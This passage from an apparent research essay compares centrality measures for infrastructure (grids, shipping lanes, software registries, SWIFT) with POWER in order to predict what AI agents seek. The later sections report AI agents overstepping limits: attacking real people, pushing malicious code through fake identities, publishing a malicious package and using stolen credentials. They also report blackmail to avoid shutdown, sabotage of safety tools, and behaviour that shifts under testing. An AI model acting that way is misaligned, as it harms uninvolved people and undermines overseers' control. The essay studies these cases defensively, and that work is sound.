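
On the five-person line, let x be the score of the centre, y that of a position next to it, and z that of an end. The formula gives three equations:

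- x = 2α + 2βy
- y = 2α + β(x + z)
- z = α + βy

Solving them gives the proportions

x : y : z = (2 + 4β) : (2 + 3β) : (1 + 2β)

In each bracket, the first number is the node's degree, and the number multiplying β counts its two-step walks. The centre's lead over its neighbours is therefore proportional to β. The centre scores higher when β is positive and lower when β is negative, so the sign of β alone decides which position comes first on this graph.

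With β = −0.2, Bonacich's measure scores the positions next to the centre, the centre and the ends in the proportions 1.4 to 1.2 to 0.6, which matches the order of the experimental results. It also accounts for the difference between the centre and the ends. Cook and colleagues had expected these to be equally weak, but the centre did somewhat better in the experiment and in all four simulations.

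In the seven-person network, the scores put the wrong position first whatever the value of β. The degrees of each node's neighbours add up to twice its own degree, so the scores are always proportional to degree. The centre scores 3, while the positions that earn the most score 2. Bonacich got the right order by setting β to −0.4 and letting the outer positions count towards their neighbours' scores but not the other way round, which he called an ad hoc solution. Counting the competitors for each deal gives the right answer without any adjustment.

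The size of β can matter as much as its sign. For the ten-person network, *Find Bonacich Power Centrality Scores of Network Positions*, a documentation page for the graph software igraph, gives the centre a score of 1.00 and the outer positions 0.33 at β = −0.2. At β = −0.4 the scores are −1.00 and −0.33, which puts the centre last, although it did better than the outer positions in the simulations. The documentation therefore advises users to have a principled reason for their choice of β. Rodan (2011), in *Choosing the ‘β’ Parameter When Using the Bonacich Power Measure*, found little guidance in the literature on choosing β. Bonacich suggested fitting it to observed outcomes, but a forecaster doesn't have those yet. The forecaster would first have to work out whether the agents' connections will help them or give their rivals more options.

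## Observation: central points in real infrastructure

A node in a state graph is a whole situation, while a node on a map of infrastructure is a single thing, such as a port, a substation or a supplier, so its centrality isn't the score of any state. An agent moves through a state graph, but on a shipping map the cargo moves, and the agent may simply want to control a port. A port that is only a waypoint for cargo can therefore be worth holding while the agent's goal is still open.

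### Worlds with parts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, accepted the definition of POWER as basically correct but objected to the model behind it. A Markov decision process represents everything from the agent's battery to the weather as a single state with no parts, so theorems about states don't explain which features of a world make goals converge. Wentworth would describe the world as a network of variables, where each depends directly on certain others and the agent sets some of them.

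Wentworth's example is a real-time strategy game. Players constantly build and lose units and buildings, so a full description of the game is long and soon out of date. But building anything uses resources, and what happens much later depends mainly on a few resource counts. More generally, Wentworth claims that only a few of the variables near an agent affect anything far away, so agents with different distant goals will compete to control the same few. He expected this account to agree with POWER. Turner welcomed the criticism and added that an agent has a reason to control these variables only if it cares about something that depends on them.

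A small supply network shows how the two kinds of graph are related. Suppose four factories make different products. Each needs screws, which it can buy from either of two screw makers, and cutting tools, which it can buy only from one toolmaker. The toolmaker needs a special steel from the only mill that produces it, and the mill has no other customers.

Suppose also that agents care only about which of the four factories are running, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible states. An agent that controls the toolmaker can choose which factories to supply, so it can bring about any of the 16. An agent that controls the steel mill can only keep all four factories running or stop them all. An agent that controls one screw maker can't change the state, because the factories will buy from the other.

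The table compares these positions with the map of who trades with whom. If the rewards for the 16 combinations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, POWER is n/(n + 1) for n reachable states, as before.

| Business | Links | Total distance | Betweenness (of 21 pairs) | Businesses that depend on it | States its controller can reach | POWER of controlling it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolmaker | **5** | **9** | **8** | 4 | **16** | **0.94** |
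| Steel mill | 1 | 15 | 0 | **5** | 2 | 0.67 |
| A factory | 3 | 11 | 1.25 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| A screw maker | 4 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.50 |

The toolmaker ranks first on all four centralities and on eigenvector centrality, and controlling it brings the most POWER. The steel mill ranks last on all four, yet controlling it brings more POWER than controlling a screw maker, and losing it would stop every factory. The mill's owner might gain more than the table suggests by refusing to supply steel unless the toolmaker does what the owner wants.

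Centrality measures fail to identify the mill because the map doesn't show that steel has no substitute. Ranking suppliers by how many businesses depend on them, directly or through others, puts the mill first. But this ranking also ignores substitutes, so it ties the screw makers with the toolmaker. An agent that controlled both screw makers could reach all 16 states, but controlling only one would give it no choice. Capacity also matters, because if each screw maker could supply only two factories, losing either screw maker would stop two factories.

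### Power grids

Betweenness counts only shortest paths, but electricity spreads over all available lines. If two routes connect a power station to a town and one has twice the resistance of the other, the higher-resistance route still carries a third of the power. When a line fails, flows shift across the network, which can overload lines that are not next to the failed one.

Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack (2010), in *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?*, tested how much this matters. They used data on 40 areas of the eastern US grid, with 336 to 1,473 nodes each, and a standard 300-node test network. In each network they simulated the loss of up to ten nodes, chosen at random, by number of links, by betweenness, or by how much power the nodes carried (either the most or the least).

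They then measured the damage by the average distance between nodes, by connectivity loss (the average share of generators that a node can no longer reach), and by the size of the blackout in a model of power flow. In that model, overloaded lines switch off and shift their load onto others.

Each yardstick picked out different nodes as the most important:

| Measure of damage | Nodes whose loss did the most damage |
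|---|---|
| Average distance | Those with the highest betweenness |
| Connectivity loss | Those with the most links |
| Blackout size | Those carrying the most power |

Losing the ten nodes that carried the most power led to an average blackout of 72%, compared with 20% for ten random nodes and 5% for the ten that carried the least. An earlier graph-based paper, which had attracted attention from government and the press, had argued that failures at lightly loaded nodes could do disproportionate harm. The power-flow model's results did not support that claim, although the two papers measured load differently.

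Connectivity loss was also a poor guide to the size of individual blackouts. The correlation between the two was 0.477 over all simulations. It was 0.621 when Hines and colleagues removed nodes in order of degree, but only 0.138 when they removed them in order of betweenness, where connectivity loss accounted for about 2% of the variation in blackout size. Many disturbances with a connectivity loss of less than 10% produced very large blackouts.

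This is mainly evidence against measuring damage on a plain graph. Betweenness identified important nodes reasonably well, since losing high-betweenness nodes caused larger blackouts than losing random ones. Hines and colleagues conclude that protecting substations with high traffic, high degree or high betweenness is likely to be cost-effective. They simulated the blackouts with a model that simplifies the physics and the actions of grid operators but includes the cascades that a plain graph leaves out.

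### Shipping

Ships do tend to take short routes, so betweenness ought to work better at sea. *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions* (Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek, 2026) simulates 35,954 ships and 1,651 ports. Each ship picks its next port based on its last two, with probabilities estimated from real voyages, and looks for a new route when a passage closes. The correlation between simulated and real traffic is 0.99 for average traffic at ports and 0.65 for the changes in traffic after a container ship blocked the Suez Canal in 2021.

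As a benchmark, they calculated the share of each port's expected arrivals whose shortest route runs through a given passage. Added up over all ports, this amounts to goal-weighted betweenness with real traffic as the weights. That makes it about as favorable a test of the measure as possible, but it still didn't predict the losses. For a 30-day closure of the Strait of Malacca, the benchmark greatly overstated the worldwide loss of arrivals, because ships can take a short detour. It understated the loss for the Suez and Panama canals, because a ship delayed on one leg is also late for its later port calls.

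The cost of the detour plays a large part in another model. Veetil and Vemmarath (2026), in *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions*, estimated what closing each of twelve passages for a year would cost 87 economies with 50 sectors each. They assume that a tenth of the affected sea trade still gets through a closed passage. If there is a way round, the share of trade that survives the detour is

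D / (D + Δ)

where D is the length of the normal voyage and Δ is the extra distance. A detour of 500 miles on a voyage of 9,500 miles therefore saves 95% of the trade. Buyers and sellers then look for other partners, and whatever shortages remain spread through the supply chains. The table gives the results for nine of the passages.

| Passage | Way round by sea | Loss of world GDP |
|---|---|---|
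| Strait of Hormuz | None | **2.83%** |
| Panama Canal | Cape Horn | 0.32% |
| Strait of Gibraltar | Cape of Good Hope | 0.28% |
| Suez Canal | Cape of Good Hope | 0.26% |
| Turkish Straits | None | 0.26% |
| Danish Straits | None | 0.24% |
| Strait of Malacca | Lombok and Sunda straits | 0.17% |
| Taiwan–Luzon corridor | East of Taiwan | 0.14% |
| Kerch Strait | None | 0.01% or less |

A large share of the world's long-haul routes pass through Malacca, but closing it costs little because the detour is short. It resembles Fernando in the kite, which an agent starting at Carol can bypass with one extra step. Hormuz is more like Heather for an agent at Ike or Jane. It is a dominator, because every voyage between the Persian Gulf and the open sea must pass through it. The estimated loss from closing Hormuz is almost three times the value of the goods that pass through it on their way to other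 producers, which is about 1% of world GDP.

A passage can have no detour and still matter little to the world. The Kerch Strait has no detour either, and Ukraine would lose about 0.8% of its GDP if the strait closed, but little trade passes through it and the buyers can find other suppliers. The Gulf's customers mostly can't, and in the model, buyers and sellers find new partners for less than a third of the trade that a Hormuz closure displaces, compared with seven-tenths at every other passage.

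The figure for Hormuz depends heavily on the assumptions. Counting the pipelines that bypass the strait could reduce the loss by up to half, and allowing displaced trade to return through the closed passage reduces it to 1.01%. Both results are still well above the 0.32% for Panama, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figure for Hormuz.

Ranking the passages also takes less modelling than estimating the total loss at each. Shortages that spread through supply chains multiply the direct loss by a similar factor at every passage, between 4.1 and 5.4, while the direct losses differ by a factor of about 500. An analyst who can estimate how much trade would fail to get through and not be replaced could probably rank the passages roughly correctly without simulating the rest of the world economy. This doesn't work for individual countries. Brunei's trade through Hormuz in goods used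 for production is worth less than 1% of its GDP, but the country would lose 16% of its GDP because the refineries and utilities that buy its oil and gas would be short of Gulf supplies.

Iran shut the Strait of Hormuz at the end of February 2026, and recorded transits fell by 96% between February and March. The pipelines that end outside the strait then carried about 2 million more barrels a day, equal to an eighth of the crude oil that had passed through the strait before. Veetil and Vemmarath use this closure to check some of their model's assumptions, but they think past closures can't test its loss estimates. They leave out strategic reserves and the effect of higher prices on demand, both of which soften the effects of a real closure.

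### Time and combinations

A plain graph doesn't represent time, so a node that can reopen in a day looks the same as one that will be out of use for months. In the ship simulation, each extra day of a Suez closure reduces worldwide arrivals by about 3% of a normal day's total, however long the closure has already lasted. At Hormuz, the loss per extra day grows as the closure continues. A 14-day closure has hardly any effect, a 28-day closure reduces arrivals by 0.74 of a normal day's total, and a 56-day closure reduces them by 2.54 times that total.

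The loss also depends on whether ships know the reopening date. When Suez, Panama and Malacca all closed for 50 days without warning, the fleet lost 4.62 days of arrivals. The loss fell to 3.78 days if ships knew from the start when the passages would reopen, because fewer of them waited or turned round unnecessarily. Knowing the closure date in advance but not the reopening date reduced it only to 4.43 days. Announcing a reliable reopening date could therefore let a defender reduce the damage with little effort, though losses from the longer routes would still build up until the passages opened.

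The loss from removing several nodes isn't always the sum of their separate losses either. The Bab-el-Mandeb strait and the Suez Canal are on the same route and share a detour, so once one is closed, closing the other stops little additional traffic. Veetil and Vemmarath estimate that the loss from closing both along with Hormuz would be about a tenth smaller than the sum of the three separate losses. For the screw makers, the combined loss is larger than the sum, because losing either one alone has no effect but losing both stops every factory. Ranking nodes one at a time therefore overstates the combined importance of nodes in a line and understates that of nodes that can replace each other.

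### Software packages

Programmers build software from packages written by others, and those packages depend on further packages. In a graph of these dependencies, an edge means that one package needs another. *Modeling Dependency-Propagated Ecosystem Impact of Changes in Maintenance Activities* (Tsakpinis, Schwenger and Pretschner, 2026) studies 718,750 packages in PyPI, the main public registry for Python, with about 2.07 million dependencies between them.

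Each package has a maintenance score from 0 to 10, based on its activity over the past 90 days. A package's impact is the change in this score multiplied by the number of packages that depend on it directly or indirectly, plus one for the package itself. If every package improved to a score of 10, 730 of them, or 0.1%, would account for 80% of the total impact. The same 730 would account for 82% if every package fell to 0.

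The same count ranked the steel mill first in the supply network, and it has the same weakness here. It treats every dependency as equally important and doesn't account for whether another package could do the job. The maintenance score is also crude, since a small package that works well may need no changes for 90 days. Tsakpinis and colleagues present the two scenarios as bounds for comparing packages, and they don't expect real funding to produce such changes.

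Measures of importance also rank packages differently here. PageRank is a relative of eigenvector centrality in which each node shares its score among the nodes it points to. The rank correlation between a package's PageRank and its number of downloads was only 0.31. Existing support schemes also differ in how many packages they reach. The owners of 20,433 packages had received at least one donation through GitHub Sponsors, a funding service for programmers, but those packages accounted for only 28% of the modelled impact of improvements. Ecosyste.ms, which funds widely reused projects, supported 97 packages that accounted for 26%.

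Of the 730 high-impact packages, 311 (42.6%) appeared to have a single maintainer. The true figure may be lower, because Tsakpinis and colleagues counted every project under a personal account as having one maintainer, even if other people help. A package that thousands of others rely on is at much greater risk if one tired volunteer maintains it, so defenders still need this sort of information, which no centrality measure includes.

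*Structural and Connectivity Patterns in the Maven Central Software Dependency Network* (Ogenrwot, Businge and Arifuzzaman, 2025) reports that the hubs of a large Java software registry, which rank highest by both PageRank and betweenness, are mostly basic infrastructure, including testing frameworks and general-purpose utilities. The effect of a hub's failure depends on what its edges mean. Developers use a testing framework to check a program and usually leave it out of the finished product, so its failure would delay new versions but wouldn't stop most programs that are already running. Ogenrwot and colleagues also built their 1.4-million-node graph outwards from the 5,000 items with the most incoming dependencies, which makes it less surprising that hubs dominate it.

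A plain dependency graph also draws the same edge whether a package requires a particular version of another package or merely allows it. Among 378,573 Python packages, *PyPitfall* (2025) identified 4,655 (about 1.2%) that explicitly require a version with known vulnerabilities and another 141,044 (about 37%) that merely allow one. Packages in the larger group can usually move to a safer version without any change by their authors, while those in the smaller group have to wait for someone to edit the requirement. The graph makes both groups look equally exposed.

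### AI chips

Some businesses in the supply chain for advanced AI chips are in the same position as the steel mill. The Dutch company ASML has long been the only commercial maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns, and it sells them to only a few chipmakers. Ranked by number of customers, ASML would fall far below an ordinary wholesaler of electronic parts, even though its customers, unlike the wholesaler's, have no other supplier.

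Maps of shipping can miss the semiconductor industry almost entirely. Veetil and Vemmarath note that Taiwan's semiconductors left the island by air in their benchmark year, so closing a strait doesn't stop them. They estimate that losing the Taiwan–Luzon sea corridor would cost 0.14% of world GDP. That figure doesn't measure the cost of losing the island's chip factories, which requires a graph of suppliers where an edge means that one firm can't produce without another.

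### Watching and cutting off

Control of a node often depends on law. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes two ways states can use the hubs of global networks against each other. The panopticon effect is a state's ability to learn from the information that passes through a hub it has access to. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people can easily watch everybody else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or punish others' use of the hub.

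These effects call for different measures. How much a state can learn by watching a node depends on how much traffic passes through it, even if the senders have other routes they don't use. Betweenness is a reasonable estimate of that traffic. Cutting off traffic works only if the alternatives are missing or much worse, so dominators and the length of detours are better guides. The Strait of Malacca, for example, would be an excellent place to observe shipping but a fairly poor place to stop it, because ships could take other routes that aren't much worse.

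Farrell and Newman argue that a state can exploit a hub's central position only if it also has physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the hub orders. Their main example is SWIFT, a cooperative based near Brussels that banks use to send each other payment instructions. SWIFT carried its first message in 1977, and by 2016 it handled more than 6.5 billion messages a year for about 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies together have the jurisdiction and institutions to obtain data from SWIFT and exclude others from it, if they agree.

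The United States can use the internet's hubs to collect information, but not to shut other states out. Much of the traffic passes through a few exchange points and large companies within American jurisdiction, so the government doesn't need its allies' consent to collect information. But it lacks the domestic institutions to demand that the hubs exclude other states. In Europe, privacy law limits the data that internet providers may collect or store, so governments there have less to gain from the hubs. The same hub can therefore be very useful to one state and of little use to another, even though its centrality is the same for both.

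The financial case is a good example of a convergent instrumental target. The United States has used its position in financial networks against both terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons, because the ability to see and block payments helps with both goals. The banks that set up SWIFT wanted something faster and more secure than telegrams and telex, not a tool for either goal. As more banks joined, staying out became a greater disadvantage.

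Farrell and Newman think such hubs are hard to displace in the short to medium term, because leaving one makes sense only if many others leave too. Using a hub as a weapon can make it easier to displace. For example, Britain dominated the world's submarine telegraph cables before the First World War, and Germany responded by trying to develop wireless. A ranking of hubs can therefore become outdated partly because someone has exploited the top-ranked hub.

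### A procedure for defenders

The power-grid, shipping and software studies measured the effect of losing or neglecting a node. None of them tested where agents with different goals would go. A defender who wants to know which nodes such agents might try to control could combine their methods with the goal-weighted measures from the theory:

1. List the goals that an adversary might plausibly have and the positions from which it could start. For an AI system, the starting positions include the accounts and permissions it already has. Note whether each goal would require watching a node, cutting it off or deciding who gets its supplies.
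2. Draw a separate graph for each thing that flows, such as power, cargo, payments or software, and weight each pair of start and goal by how likely it is. Where traffic takes the shortest paths, use these weights to calculate betweenness.
3. Remove each node in turn and work out what still gets through. Use a physical model if the flow obeys physical laws, and allow for spare capacity, substitutes and the time that repairs would take. Repeat this for groups of nodes that could replace each other.
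4. Find out who can give orders at each node, whether through the law, ownership or technical access.
5. Compare the rankings from several measures, and repeat the calculation with some links down, since the most central node can change when links fail, as Bao and colleagues found.

Nodes that rank near the top on every measure, like the toolmaker, are the obvious ones to protect first. Nodes on which the measures disagree deserve the most attention. High betweenness with a small loss, as at Malacca, suggests that a node is more useful to watch than to cut off. Low centrality with a large loss suggests a node like the steel mill, which a list of hubs would leave out. The weights in step 2 are guesses, so it is worth checking whether changing them changes the top few nodes.

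A defender can also make a node less attractive by adding a substitute. If a second toolmaker could supply all four factories, an agent that controlled only the first could reach one state instead of 16, and the POWER of controlling it would fall from 0.94 to 0.50. The second toolmaker would still depend on the steel mill, so controlling the mill would be as useful as before until it also had a competitor.

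## Observation: what AI agents have been seen to seek

In 2026, several AI agents took over real accounts and systems, or tried to, while pursuing goals people had assigned them. The records of these incidents show which intermediate positions the agents tried to reach, so they are the most direct evidence so far of what such agents seek. But an incident with a single goal has at least three possible explanations: the agent may have sought something as a step toward that goal, as a resource useful for many goals, or out of a habit learned in training.

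These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the circumstances change:

| The agent sought it as | With a different goal | With the same goal, if it no longer helps |
|---|---|---|
| A waypoint for one task | Usually stops seeking it | Stops seeking it |
| A resource useful for many goals | Usually still seeks it | Stops seeking it |
| A habit learned in training | Still seeks it | Still seeks it |

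The explanations can overlap, since an agent might get into the habit of collecting credentials because they were useful in most of its training tasks. Even so, showing convergence requires observing the behavior across many goals and checking that the thing sought was useful for them.

### The July 2026 test

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026, it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data, called the flag, on a simulated network. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.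 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, about 21%.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used several fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026).

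Mythos 5 found the project by searching for software related to the exercise's theme. The project was not on the intended route to the flag, and its maintainer had no connection with the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then treated ordinary features of the project, such as its releases having only a few downloads, as signs that the exercise's designers had planted it.

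In a graph of software dependencies, a project with so few users would probably rank near the bottom by centrality. An agent looking for software that many others rely on would have chosen a different target. The project was a step toward the agent's goal only under the agent's own, apparently mistaken, understanding of the exercise, so no centrality measure calculated on the real network would have identified it.

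UK AISI concluded that the agent acted as it did to complete its assigned task. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to complete within its intended scope. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because the agent also took unsanctioned actions in runs where it had the instructions it needed.

One agent left behind accounts and other material that later agents found and used. All the agents were working on the same challenge, so this is not evidence that different goals lead agents to the same resource.

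### Replaying the incident

Järviniemi and colleagues restarted the task from a point just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

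The researchers asked the model about the situation separately. With about four edits, it began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person, but its behaviour didn't change to match. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they had answered that doing so would cause harm. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models.

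The replays fit poorly with the simplest version of the waypoint explanation. An agent that wants only the flag should lose interest in a project once it has good evidence that the project is unrelated to the exercise. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the agent might still hope that a machine in the exercise uses the software, but persisting despite it looks more like a habit. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them complete the task. They describe their evidence as relatively indirect, because they lacked information about the training. If they are right, the models have a habit of persisting with a plan rather than of acquiring power.

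### A hundred variations on one goal

To test whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave an agent a cybersecurity challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason that appeared in the models' reasoning when they didn't.

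| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | **60%** | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
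| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models at 0% stopped for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so its rate might rise if the same moves were easier. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model reached its text length limit in 153 of its 200 runs.

The models' awareness of being tested makes the comparison harder. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so it might behave differently on a real network. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models' low rates could reflect better training or better detection of tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK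 AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

These results don't test convergence, because the scenarios vary the setting but always assign the same kind of goal. The 60% rate shows that Mythos 5's behaviour was not confined to one exercise, but not how often the model would try to compromise other people's software if its task were to book a venue or analyse a data set.

### Money, accounts and servers

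Another group of incidents more closely matches the resources that Bostrom and Omohundro listed. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to publish a malicious package on the Python registry PyPI. It needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number that cost money. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service, registered the account and published the package. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

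The sequence fits the waypoint explanation well, although money, accounts and credentials are useful for a very wide range of goals. Each item was a means of getting the next one, and the model stopped looking for money once it found a free email service. If it had wanted money as a general reserve, the free service would have given it no reason to stop. Anthropic found no evidence "of goals beyond the assigned task" in any of the four cases.

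Anthropic did find what it calls recklessness and biased reasoning, where the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It could not trace the bias to a single cause in training. The bias did not increase during the training runs it examined, and more alignment training reduced the bias. This gives the habit explanation some support here too, though again the habit is one of pressing on with the task.

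The models also responded differently to new information. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, but it attacked much less often in replays with added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real, but it continued in most replays.

Anthropic's October report describes milder cases. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories:

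- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier incidents. Only the server is clearly useful for many unrelated goals. The restricted data and the shortened links look like ways round an obstacle in a particular task, and submitting a form gives an agent no obvious lasting advantage.

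These incidents can't show how often agents seek resources, because Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for unauthorised access and harm. Damage an agent caused for a very specific reason would count as an incident, but keeping a permission it no longer needed might not.

### Tests of self-preservation

Self-preservation is the best-known candidate for a convergent goal, and Anthropic tested it in 2025. It placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company where the model's continued operation appeared at risk. The Jerusalem Post reports blackmail and other misconduct in up to 96% of tested scenarios. In one run, the model found emails suggesting it would be shut down and threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. Misconduct was most likely when the model faced replacement or a conflict between its assigned goals, and models from other companies behaved similarly.

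We would expect this from the theorems on shutdown if the model was protecting its ability to pursue a goal. But 96% is the highest rate in scenarios designed to provoke the behaviour, and the model was also trained on many stories about AI systems that fight for survival. Anthropic now believes that such text was the original source of the blackmail, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Anthropic also says that its newer models no longer show the behaviour. If so, a threat of replacement isn't enough by itself to make a capable model blackmail someone, even when staying in operation would help with its task.

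To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could change the scenario so that the company tells the model its replacement will pursue exactly the same goal just as well. A model that resists replacement only to complete its task should then accept being replaced, while one that has learned to imitate fictional machines might still resist.

Other tests look for misconduct without a threat of shutdown. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues gave four models the role of coding assistants inside an AI laboratory, where they had many opportunities to interfere. The study found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two of the models frequently refused to take part in the research. In case studies from July 2026, Anthropic describes models that disobeyed their instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human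 coworker. Influence over a coworker could help with many goals, but protecting a model and shaping an evaluation seem to be more specific aims.

Training can also produce unintended misconduct. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experimental Anthropic model, trained on real coding environments, that began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although researchers had neither trained nor instructed it to do so. An observer who saw only the sabotage could easily mistake it for a strategy the model had devised to achieve its current goal.

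Models' suspicion that they are being tested could also affect this evidence, and they don't always mention it. In the 100 scenarios built by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 rarely mentioned while working that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test as at least part of the purpose, though the question may have prompted some of these. Suspicion could lower or raise the rates, because a model might behave well if it thinks someone is checking, or play along with a dramatic plot if it thinks nothing is at stake.

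### A test that would measure convergence

None of these investigations calculated the centrality of what the agents sought. The two Mythos 5 attacks also give conflicting evidence about whether agents seek central targets, since the software project in the July test had few users, while PyPI is a hub from which most Python users get their software. A direct test would need many goals, one environment whose state graph is fully known, and predictions recorded before any agent runs.

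The environment could be a simulated office with a few hundred states, where an agent can obtain files, tools, budgets and permissions. Every move should be allowed, so that agents have less reason to suspect an alignment test and a refusal to break rules can't hide a preference for resources. The agents should learn the map first, as the people in the route-planning experiment did, so that they don't take detours just to explore.

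The researchers would then draw at least 100 goals from a published distribution, including some for which the obvious resources are useless. The number of goals matters more than the number of runs per goal, because running a single goal 500 times would give a precise rate for that goal but no evidence of convergence. With one run for each of 100 independently drawn goals, the standard error on the share of goals for which agents visit a given state is at most 5 percentage points.

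Each goal would appear in two conditions. In one, the agent knows its goal from the start. In the other, it has some free time to move around before it learns the goal. The kite shows why both are necessary. For a far-sighted agent that starts at Jane, with all ten nodes (including Jane) equally likely as goals, the predictions are:

| Node | Visits it when the goal is known | Waits there when the goal is unknown (γ = 0.9) |
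|---|---|---|
| Ike | **90%** | No |
| Heather | 80% | No |
| Fernando, Garth | 35% each | **Yes, at either one** |
| Diane | 10% | No |

The percentages include trips that end at the node. If the goal is Jane, the agent stays where it is. A study with only the first condition would favour measures of waypoints, while one with only the second would favour POWER and closeness. The office would also need several starting points, because the most likely waypoint depends on where the agent begins.

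Before the first run, the researchers would publish the list of states, the discount factor and the ranking from each measure, including the goal-weighted versions. Otherwise they could try different state descriptions and discount factors afterwards until one measure fitted the results. They would also publish the routes of a program that always takes a shortest path. An agent that knows its goal and the map has no reason to collect a permission that doesn't speed up its task, so visits beyond those of the shortest-path program would be a sign of something other than efficient planning.

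A final set of runs would test whether agents seek a target out of habit. The researchers would keep an administrator account in the office under the same name, but it would no longer open anything, and the map would show this clearly. Agents that had sought the account because it was useful should now ignore it. The researchers would also repeat every goal with several wordings of the prompt and report the results separately, since a target that agents seek under only one wording would be weak evidence of convergence, even if they sought it across many goals.
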